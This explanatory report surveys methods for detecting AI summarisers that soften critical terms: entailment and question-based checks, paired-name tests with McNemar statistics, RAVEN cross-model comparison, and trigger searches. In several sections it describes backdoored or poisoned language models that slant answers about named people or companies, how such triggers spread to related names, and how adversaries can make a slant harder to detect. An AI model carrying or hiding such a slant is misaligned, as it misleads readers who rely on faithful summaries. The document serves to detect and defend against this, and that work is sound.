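Two-way entailment can also prevent softening. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a program that rewrites informal claims from conversations before other software fact-checks them. The program accepts a rewrite only if entailment in both directions and a similarity score support it, and otherwise keeps the original claim. A summarising service could check critical terms the same way and keep the source's own word in doubtful cases.

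### Questions answered from both texts

A checker can also ask a language model the same question twice, once with the source and once with the summary. If the summary has changed "concealed" to "managed", the answers to "What did the firm do about the defect?" should be "concealed it" from the source and "managed it" from the summary. These short answers are easier to compare than long sentences.

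The question must not contain the critical term. The answer to "What did the firm conceal?" is "a defect" in the source, and a model may well give the same answer from the altered summary. A check for softening also needs questions based on the source. *CLATTER* (2025), a comparison of ways to check claims, includes a method that generates questions from the claim under test. Applied to the altered summary, that method would produce questions about managing a defect, and possibly none about hiding it.

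Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, used such questions to help English speakers judge translations into languages they can't read:

1. A model writes questions based on an English sentence and facts that follow from it.
2. It answers them from that sentence.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the questions again from the result.
4. A program measures how far the two sets of answers agree.

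The researchers made eight kinds of changes to translations of COVID-19 texts into five languages. Agreement between the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes that altered the meaning. With real errors in medical translations, simulated decisions to accept or reject a text were more accurate with this method than with the other metrics tested.

Ki and colleagues classed planted changes of intensity, such as "very small" for "small", as minor, along with misspellings and synonyms. They chose the final version of their method partly because it gave similar scores to changes of the same class. A method that does well on their test therefore treats a change of intensity much like a misspelling, but a check for softening would have to class it as serious.

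Comparing the answers can also bring back the original difficulty. "Concealed it" has a word overlap of 0.5 with both "managed it" and the harmless "hid it", because each pair shares one of two words. Telling the two substitutions apart still requires a dictionary, an entailment check or a person.

### A second summary by an unrelated model

A checker can have an unrelated model summarise the same source and compare the two summaries. If the second says "hid" where the first says "managed", the checker knows which passage of the source to read. This works best when the operator, the model's supplier or a relay caused the substitution, because the second summary doesn't pass through the same systems. If the source contains hidden instructions, both models may follow them. Two models that haven't been tampered with can also both soften the source's wording, so agreement between them doesn't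 prove that a term is accurate.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, tested cross-model comparison on answers to questions. Their method, RAVEN, samples six answers per question from each model and uses two-way entailment to group those with the same meaning. It then computes

suspicion = 0.4 × uniformity + 0.6 × disagreement

Uniformity is high if a model keeps giving the same answer, and disagreement is high if other models answer differently. Both run from 0 to 100, and the main results include only scores of at least 85.

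To test RAVEN, Min and colleagues trained four models to be hostile to a public figure, using 100 slanted examples. RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about that person, depending on the model, with average scores of 86.5 to 91.7. But it also found unusual answers from unmodified models on 9 of 12 topics, and some of those scored 100. The researchers therefore treat a flag as a reason for review, not as proof of manipulation.

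A hostile answer is much easier to notice than a single softened verb. RAVEN compares the meaning of whole answers, but detecting softening by comparing summaries requires matching them fact by fact. Two faithful summaries may select different facts, so many terms in one will have no counterpart in the other.

### What the radiology study adds

Paschali and colleagues tested whether changed terms in radiology reports reach patients' summaries. They used a dictionary of 247 terms with 985 alternatives, in seven categories: descriptors such as "mild" (63 terms), pathology (57), anatomy (47), location (38), findings (25), confidence terms (9) and types of examination (8). Measurements are an eighth category, but they have no dictionary entries because the program changes the numbers directly.

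To build the dictionary, a program extracted medical terms from more than 13,000 reports. It used embeddings to find alternatives that were related to each term but not synonymous, and discarded any that belonged to a different category from the original term. For descriptors and confidence terms, it used opposites where possible, such as "mild" and "severe". A radiologist then checked that the substitutions would change how someone interprets a report.

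For the main experiment, the researchers took 100 reports from each of three collections and changed one, up to four or up to sixteen terms in each report. Six models summarised the original and altered versions, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed one. GPT-5 then judged the 10,800 pairs of summaries.

GPT-5-mini, the most faithful summariser, fully reflected the changes in about 39% to 40% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42% to 43%. In the remaining 18% or so, the summary reflected none of them. When a report contained more changes, the summary was more likely to reflect at least one and less likely to reflect all of them. GPT-5-mini was more reliable when the researchers deleted whole findings instead of changing single words, fully reflecting the deletion in 87% to 90% of cases.

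In one case, the edited report described enlarged lymph nodes as "marked" instead of "mild". Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". GPT-5 rated this summary as faithful when asked a general question about faithfulness, but gave it zero for reflecting the change. Only the question about the specific term revealed that the severity was missing.

The detailed prompt told models to avoid needlessly alarming language and to be reassuring where appropriate. Across all six models, the odds of a better score for reflecting changed terms were 16% lower with this prompt than with the short one. The request for reassurance may have led models to soften some terms, but the prompts also differed in other ways. GPT-5-mini did slightly better with the detailed prompt across all types of edit.

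The study can't show how often models soften findings, because it counts changes that make a finding sound worse together with changes that make it sound better. The scores also depend on the judge. When MedGemma, a medical model, was the judge, its own summaries scored as the most faithful.

The design would test for softening if researchers changed the summary instead of the source:

1. Keep only the replacements that weaken a term, such as "mild" for "severe". Add smaller steps, such as "considerable" for "severe", because an adversary would avoid a crude reversal.
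2. Take summaries that experts have confirmed as faithful, and replace one or a few terms in each.
3. Run every check on the edited and unedited versions. Count how many replacements it finds and how many correct terms it flags.

The dictionary is also useful without an experiment. A program could use it to search each report for severity and confidence terms, and send the summary to a person if any term has no counterpart in the summary. Paschali and colleagues suggest a similar rule for quality control in hospitals.

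### Translation, plain language and collections of reviews

In translation, a milder-looking word may be the normal equivalent. The French "un accident grave" is usually translated as "a serious accident", although the English word "grave" sounds stronger. The checker should compare the translation with what competent translators write in similar texts, which requires a bilingual list of terms or a person who knows both languages. Translating the text back into the original language can expose a weakened term, but it can also introduce one.

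The limit on how much a summary's tone may change has to suit the language. Krasitskii and colleagues found that the spread of sentiment fell by 25% from source to summary in English and by 38% in Hungarian, so a limit based on English would flag too many Hungarian summaries. They used machine translations for this comparison, which may account for part of the gap.

A plain-language rewrite has to change words without changing the severity they convey. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), human raters scored the simplicity of terms in rewritten medical abstracts separately from their accuracy, and judged faithfulness against the original abstract rather than general medical opinion. A check for softened terms should do the same, because a milder word may agree with what most doctors think and still misreport the study.

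Plain-language texts often add explanations. *PlainQAFact* (2025) describes a program that separates sentences that simplify the source from sentences that explain it, and looks up outside knowledge to check the explanations. This is useful because an added sentence such as "This is usually harmless" can soften a finding without replacing any term, and the source may contain nothing to compare it with.

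When a summary covers many reviews, its proportions matter as well as its words. A simple measure is

shift = share of critical statements in the summary − share of critical statements in the reviews

If six of eight reviews are critical but only two of the summary's four statements are, the critical share falls from 75% to 50%, a shift of −25 percentage points.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, used more elaborate versions of this comparison for sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. A model split each summary into single opinions, and a program compared their distribution with that of the source texts. The researchers also tried a prompt that made the summariser count the opinions before writing. This lowered one measure of imbalance from 30.8 to 27.3 with GPT-4o-mini, but raised it from 28.0 to 33.9 with the smaller Llama 3 8B. They did not test whether the summaries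 used milder wording. A summary can have the right share of complaints and still turn "the battery caught fire" into "some users had battery problems", so the strongest complaints also need a term-by-term check.

### Cost

If a summary has ten sentences and the report has 1,000, checking every pair of sentences for entailment in both directions takes 2 × 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 runs of the model. If a program first picks the five most similar source sentences for each summary sentence, 100 runs are enough, but those five may not include the one that contains "concealed".

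Starting from the critical terms takes less work. A report with 20 of them needs at most 20 matches in the summary, and the automatic checks only have to compare short statements. Dictionary checks take very little computation, so a service could run them on every summary, send the flagged terms to an entailment or question-based check, and leave the remaining doubtful cases to a person. However, any substitution that the dictionary misses never reaches the later checks. When an important decision depends on a summary, it is safer to check every critical term by hand.

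### When checkers disagree

People disagree about which terms to list. In Liscio and colleagues' online study, participants marked between 0 and 31 passages per article as morally framed, with an average of 6.6. People also disagree when they judge summaries. The two radiologists in Paschali and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.61 on whether a summary reflected the changed terms, but 0.50 on whether it preserved the report's certainty.

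Checkers may disagree about a weakened term partly because people often take a weaker word to rule out a stronger one. Someone who hears that a film was good may infer that it wasn't excellent. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this inference varies between word pairs and is much weaker from "warm" to "not hot". If a summary changes "fatal" to "serious", a checker who takes "serious" to mean "not fatal" will consider the summary false, while another may find it only vague.

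It therefore helps if two people mark the terms independently and record their reasons. They also need a mark for unclear cases. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) proposes categories for summary sentences that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, such as those that lose important context or merge separate statements. Its definitions apply only to problems that are "substantial enough" to affect the assessment, so people can still disagree about which sentences qualify.

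### When the source is unavailable

Without the source, a checker cannot tell whether the summary kept or weakened a term. The checker can still list words that leave the severity of an event unclear, such as "serious" and "managed", and try to find out whether anyone died and what the firm told the inspectors. A court judgment or news report about the same events may contain a stronger term, but it is another author's account and does not show which word the summarised document used.

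The checker can also ask the service to quote the sentence behind each claim, but can't verify the quotation. A second model is of little use unless it can read the document, because otherwise it can rely only on its training. Without the document, the checker may be able to say that the summary is vague or conflicts with other accounts, but not that it softens its source.

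## Which tests reveal a model that softens systematically?

A single softened term, such as "managed" where the source has "concealed", doesn't show that a model favours somebody, because ordinary models soften terms too. To show favouritism, a tester has to compare many summaries and find a difference in softening between those that concern the suspected beneficiary and those that don't.

### How often ordinary models soften

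Alessa and colleagues measured the natural rate of such changes in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed. For the reviews, the labels differed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. The rate for the interviews was 21.9% to 26.2%.

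The table shows the range across the four models for each kind of change, as a share of all summaries.

| Change of label | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9% to 13.1% | 2.8% to 6.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3% to 8.6% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9% to 2.4% | 6.2% to 21.2% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0% to 2.9% | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1% to 0.7% | 1.4% to 2.2% |

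In the interviews, all four models turned negative into neutral more often than the reverse, by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points, so they had a slight tendency to soften without any known adversary. In the reviews, they mostly toned down praise, which accounts for 21.2 of Phi-3-mini's 34.5 points. But this doesn't prove that praise is more likely to fade than criticism, because the table doesn't show how many of the original reviews were positive.

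The rate also depends heavily on the model. The researchers later added two newer models. Qwen3-4B changed the label of 45.9% of the interviews and Gemma-3-27B changed 41.9%, but the researchers did not report the direction of these changes. One peer reviewer objected that the method forces a single label on each text, though many mix praise with criticism. A small shift in emphasis could change the label of a mixed text, so the true rate of serious changes may be lower. Unmanipulated models ranged from about 22% to 46% on the same interviews, so no fixed rate can separate them from manipulated ones.

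A developer can cause softening while trying to prevent bias. To reduce changes of tone, one remedy that Alessa and colleagues tried makes words with negative sentiment less likely as the model writes. A service that adopted this remedy would probably soften reports about everyone, including firms the service has no interest in protecting.

### Softer answers in another language

The language of a request can also affect how direct a model is. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked each model every question ten times in each language. All four models were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. Asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini answered in English that the government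 does so "systematically". One of its Persian answers said only that the boundary between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in official media "is sometimes blurred".

ADL attributes the gap to the models' training data. Persian sources contain less material that identifies and rejects antisemitism, and some derogatory expressions are more normal in everyday Persian. The Persian answers were also shorter and less up to date, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English but none in Persian, so a lack of information explains part of the gap.

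The comparison is informal. ADL did not publish a count of softened answers, and its analysts worked from machine translations of the Persian answers, which could have weakened some words. A native speaker checked only 20 answers. ADL also reports 800 answers in total, but the design it describes would produce 640. If the pattern is real, its appearance in models from four competing companies makes a common cause in the training data more likely than separate manipulation of each model.

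Softening alone therefore doesn't prove intent. A summary may be milder in Persian than in English, or milder from Phi-3-mini than from Llama, without anyone having planned it. A useful test keeps the language, model and document the same and changes only the suspected trigger.

### Changing only the name

A paired-input test does this by running a model on two inputs that differ in one respect. To find out whether a model protects a certain company, a tester can proceed as follows:

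1. Take a report that uses a critical term about a company's conduct.
2. Make two copies. One names the suspected beneficiary (the target) and the other names a different company (the control).
3. Have the model summarise each copy in a new conversation, with the same request and settings.
4. Hide the company's name in both summaries, so that it can't influence the scoring, and record whether each one kept the critical term.
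5. Repeat this with many reports.

When two copies of a document differ only in a name, a model that softens everything will soften both about equally often. A consistent difference in how often it softens them has to come from the name.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this design to real records, varying gender instead of a company's name. The records were social workers' descriptions of the needs of older people in the care of a London local authority. Llama 3 rewrote each description for the opposite gender, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "she" to "he". Rickman excluded texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those about domestic violence. A program then discarded every pair that differed in the number or length of its sentences, ignoring gendered words, which left 617 pairs.

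Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were released in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019. Rickman compared the summaries for men and women by sentiment and by how often they used individual words and words from four themes, including physical health.

He also checked his sentiment classifiers for bias. One of the three he considered gave significantly different scores to the original descriptions when only the gender changed, so he dropped it. It could have made fair summaries look biased. Anyone testing how a model treats different company names should check an AI judge in the same way, by giving it two summaries that are identical except for the name.

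Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure. Gemma's summaries for men were more negative, focused more on physical and mental health, and described conditions more explicitly. Gemma also downplayed women's needs more often. The older models also showed some differences. Authorities allocate care according to need, so the person with the milder summary may receive less. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed any decisions.

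The study shows that a paired test can find differences in wording that depend on a single attribute, and that two models of similar age and size can behave very differently. But counting words across all summaries can't show what happened to a particular term. If a word for an illness is rarer in the women's summaries, Gemma may have replaced it with a milder one or left the illness out. A test for term substitution has to compare the summaries in each pair and mark weakened terms separately from missing ones, as a check of a single summary does.

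### A worked case

Suppose that a tester has 200 reports, each with one critical term, and makes a pair from each. This invented table shows in how many pairs the term survived:

| | Kept in the target's summary | Lost in the target's summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept in the control's summary** | 110 | 46 |
| **Lost in the control's summary** | 14 | 30 |

The summaries about the control kept the term in 110 + 46 = 156 cases (78%), and those about the target kept it in 110 + 14 = 124 cases (62%). The model therefore loses 22% of the terms even for the control, and an additional 16 percentage points for the target.

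McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It uses only the pairs in which the two summaries differ, because the other 140 favour neither company. If the name made no difference, each of the 60 remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 30 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

statistic = (46 − 14)² ÷ (46 + 14) = 1,024 ÷ 60 ≈ 17

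If there were no real difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 17 or higher in fewer than one in 10,000. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 23 points.

A small test can easily miss a gap like this. With 20 pairs in the same proportions, the statistic would be only about 1.7, and chance alone produces a value that high in about one test in five. Even with 200 pairs, if 60 of them differ, the smallest split that exceeds 3.84 is 38 to 22, a gap of 8 points. A model with a smaller gap would probably pass.

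The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 terms came from only ten reports, one unusual report could affect 20 pairs at once, and the result would look more certain than it is. It is safer to take one term from each report or to use a statistical method that groups terms by report.

The direction of the changes also matters, not just their number. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed the gender of patients in descriptions of emergency cases and had five models rate how urgently the patients needed treatment. GPT-4.1-Nano changed its rating in 9.9% of cases and Mistral-Small-3.2 in 12.7%, but neither clearly favoured men or women. The ratio of women to men whose urgency was underrated was 1.11 for GPT-4.1-Nano and 0.92 for Mistral-Small-3.2. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, underrated women more than twice as often as men. In the worked case, McNemar's statistic would be zero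 if the 60 differing pairs were split 30 to 30.

### Making a fair pair

A report usually identifies a company by more than its name, for example by its products, its directors or the town where it has its factory. If the tester changes only the name, the altered copy contradicts itself, which could affect the summary. *EQUITRIAGE* contains a possible example. In one comparison, changing only the patient's name altered 18.5% of the ratings and changing only the gender altered 19.2%, while changing both together altered 11.7%. The researchers interpret this to mean that a matching name and gender make the model's answers more stable.

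The remaining details might also trigger a backdoor in both copies, which would remove the gap between them. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 800 models with planted backdoors, built for testing defences. Some of these models respond negatively whenever Elon Musk is the subject. In one example, the question mentions only Tesla and its factories, but the answer still criticises the owner's "erratic management style". A tester who had replaced "Musk" with another name but left "Tesla" in the text might have found no difference between the copies.

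Controls that resemble the target too closely cause a similar problem, because a backdoor can spread to related names. In one of the *ToxScreen* models, the trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, but phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. A company's direct competitor might likewise benefit from the same softening, so it makes sense to use several controls, including some from other industries.

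Invented companies are risky as controls. A model may be more careful about accusing a real company than an imaginary one, perhaps because its developer wanted to avoid libel claims, so the controls should be real companies of similar size and reputation. The reports should be unpublished or invented. If a model recognises a famous accident from its training data, it may connect the report with the company that was responsible, whatever name the tester has inserted.

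A well-made pair still can't reveal a model that softens reports about every company. To detect this, the tester has to compare the model's summaries with those written by other models or by people. Counting favourable terms also helps. If the model drops "award-winning" as often as "concealed", it flattens language in general, but if it drops only critical terms, the change benefits the companies.

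### When the name is unknown

A tester often has no particular company in mind. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence against model spinning that tries many names in turn. The tester doesn't have to know what kind of slant the adversary wanted:

1. Have the model summarise a set of test articles.
2. Insert a candidate name into the same articles and summarise them again.
3. Turn each summary into an embedding and measure the distance between the two versions.
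4. Average the distances over all articles, then repeat the process for the next name.
5. Look for names that change the summaries much more than the others do.

Any new name changes a summary a little, so the last step needs a measure of what is unusual:

anomaly index = (average distance for this name − median for all names) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The tester calculates how far each name's average is from the median, then takes the median of those differences. Unlike an ordinary average, the MAD hardly changes if one name has an extreme value. Suppose the median is 0.20, the MAD is 0.01 and one name's average is 0.26. That name's index is 0.06 ÷ (1.4826 × 0.01), or about 4. The researchers treated anything above 2.24 as suspicious.

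The defence was tested on three models with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter", using the names of 40 large US companies as candidates. It correctly picked out "Twitter", but one altered model also had a high index for "Facebook", probably because the two names are similar in meaning. This is partly useful to a tester, because a related name may still reveal a problem with the model when the right one is missing from the list.

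The main limitation is that the method needs a list of names. It can find only names that are on the list or resemble one that is, and each added name requires a new summary of every test article, so testing 40 names on 1,000 articles takes 40,000 summaries besides the original 1,000. The method suits names better than other triggers, since a tester can at least list the companies and politicians who would gain from a slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested it only on small BART models.

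An adversary could also train a model to keep its summaries nearly the same with and without the trigger. This makes the slant harder to detect but also weaker. At one such setting, the summaries of articles with the trigger were as close to the human-written ones as the original model's were, but the slant was gone, with 40.8% of them positive compared with 41.2% for the original model.

This trade-off is less reassuring for term substitution, because an adversary who only wants "managed" in place of "concealed" needs to change very little. The distance between embeddings of whole summaries may not reflect such a small change. The test would probably work better if the tester still searched through candidate names but counted retained critical terms instead of measuring distances. The test articles would then have to contain such terms.

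Testing many names also produces false alarms. Even if the model summarized honestly for each of 40 names, the usual 5% threshold would flag two on average by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of names, which raises the threshold for McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 10.4. The invented company's value of 17 would still exceed it. Rickman also corrected for the many words he compared, using a less strict method.

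### Searching for a trigger with access to the weights

The tester in *ToxScreen* can inspect the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The models in the collection have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some backdoors make a model hostile in tone, and others make it answer dangerous requests or call harmful ones safe.

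Hughes and colleagues compared methods for finding a trigger planted in a model, and the simplest worked best. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidate words into about 150 test prompts and ranks the words by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger never found the planted one, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave in general.

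The researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a tester could find an unknown one. The ranking also took about 3.6 million answers per test. A high score doesn't prove that a word is the trigger. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random words reversed the label, so the real trigger hardly stood out.

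The models that give negative answers when Musk comes up are the closest to a summariser that protects one company, since the trigger is the subject itself. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on model size, and gave negative answers on other subjects at most 3% of the time. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because a search through unusual words can't reveal it and a tester would already have to suspect that Musk is the trigger.

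One indirect clue came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models with a trained-in tone scored up to 10% differently on it from clean models with otherwise matching training, although the backdoors hardly changed the models' average score on four standard tests of ability. A tester without a clean model for comparison would find this clue hard to use. The experiments also involved hostility in free answers, and did not test whether the methods could find a model that makes summaries slightly kinder.

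A broad check for bad behaviour cannot replace a specific test. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reported that a general-purpose automated audit gave models that had acquired a favourable sentiment in training about the same scores as a clean model.

### Comparing a model with its peers

RAVEN, a method by Min and colleagues, looks for answers that a model gives uniformly and other models disagree with. It doesn't require a pair of documents or a clean copy, but the tester still has to choose the topics in advance.

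RAVEN measures how much a model's six answers to a question vary by their semantic entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Each p is the share of answers with one particular meaning. The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same thing and about 0.45 if only one differs. RAVEN keeps only questions with an entropy of at most 0.3, so all six answers have to agree. It flags the model if at least 60% of the other models give a different answer.

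The main test covered five models and 12 sensitive topics, with 360 questions in all. Mistral 7B, for example, always praised how Tesla handled the safety of its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, while other models raised concerns about transparency. GPT-4o always said that a moderate climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the others acknowledged trade-offs. The researchers had not altered either model, and they warn that such patterns can come from training data or from the way models choose typical answers.

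As a control for the models deliberately trained to be hostile to a public figure, the researchers put other copies through the same training with shuffled labels, so that these copies learned no consistent stance. RAVEN gave the control copies low scores, which suggests that it had responded to the hostility and not to the extra training. The hostility also affected word choice, with about 87% of the hostile models' answers about the public figure containing hedges such as "supposedly influential".

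This method cannot detect a bias that most models share. With five models, each has four peers, and three of them must disagree with it before RAVEN flags it. Suppose three of the five soften reports about a company. Each has only two peers that disagree, so RAVEN flags none of them. The two models that don't soften each have three, so RAVEN could flag them instead. Min and colleagues accept this because they think patterns common to most models probably come from shared data or from society. Such patterns may well be frequent, since ADL found the same tendency in all four chatbots.

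RAVEN would also need changes to work on summaries, where consistency isn't suspicious because an honest model should describe a fatal defect as fatal every time. But a tester who has the source doesn't have to trust the majority. If four models write "serious" and one writes "fatal", the tester can check the source to see which is right.

### What a difference proves

If the 200 pairs were well made, the result in the worked case would show that this model, used in this way, keeps critical terms less often when a report names the target. That would be a good reason to complain to the service or to stop using it for reports about that company, but it wouldn't show who caused the difference or whether anyone intended it.

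A system prompt, a backdoor or a relay could each produce the same numbers. So could training on thousands of friendly articles about the company, if it made "managed" a more likely verb after the company's name. Gemma treated men and women differently in Rickman's study, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone arranged this.

A tester can narrow down the cause by running the same pairs again under other conditions:

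- **Directly with the provider, without the operator's system prompt.** If the gap disappears, the operator's instructions or a program between the model and the reader are the likely cause.
- **On the tester's own computer, if the weights are available.** If the gap remains, it comes from the weights, and no system prompt or relay is needed to explain it.
- **With an earlier version of the model.** If the gap is new, the cause is probably something that changed between the two versions.

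Each comparison needs enough pairs of its own, because a gap can shrink by chance. The results can be misleading if the service quietly uses a different model from the one the provider offers, or if two causes act at once.

Even a gap that clearly comes from the weights doesn't show that anyone intended it. Min and colleagues say that separating deliberate manipulation from accidental bias would take independent evidence, such as records of the training data and of later changes to the model. A system prompt that names the company would be stronger evidence of intent than any number of summaries. Outsiders rarely have access to such records, so an investigator may be able to prove that a model favours a company without learning whether someone made it do so.
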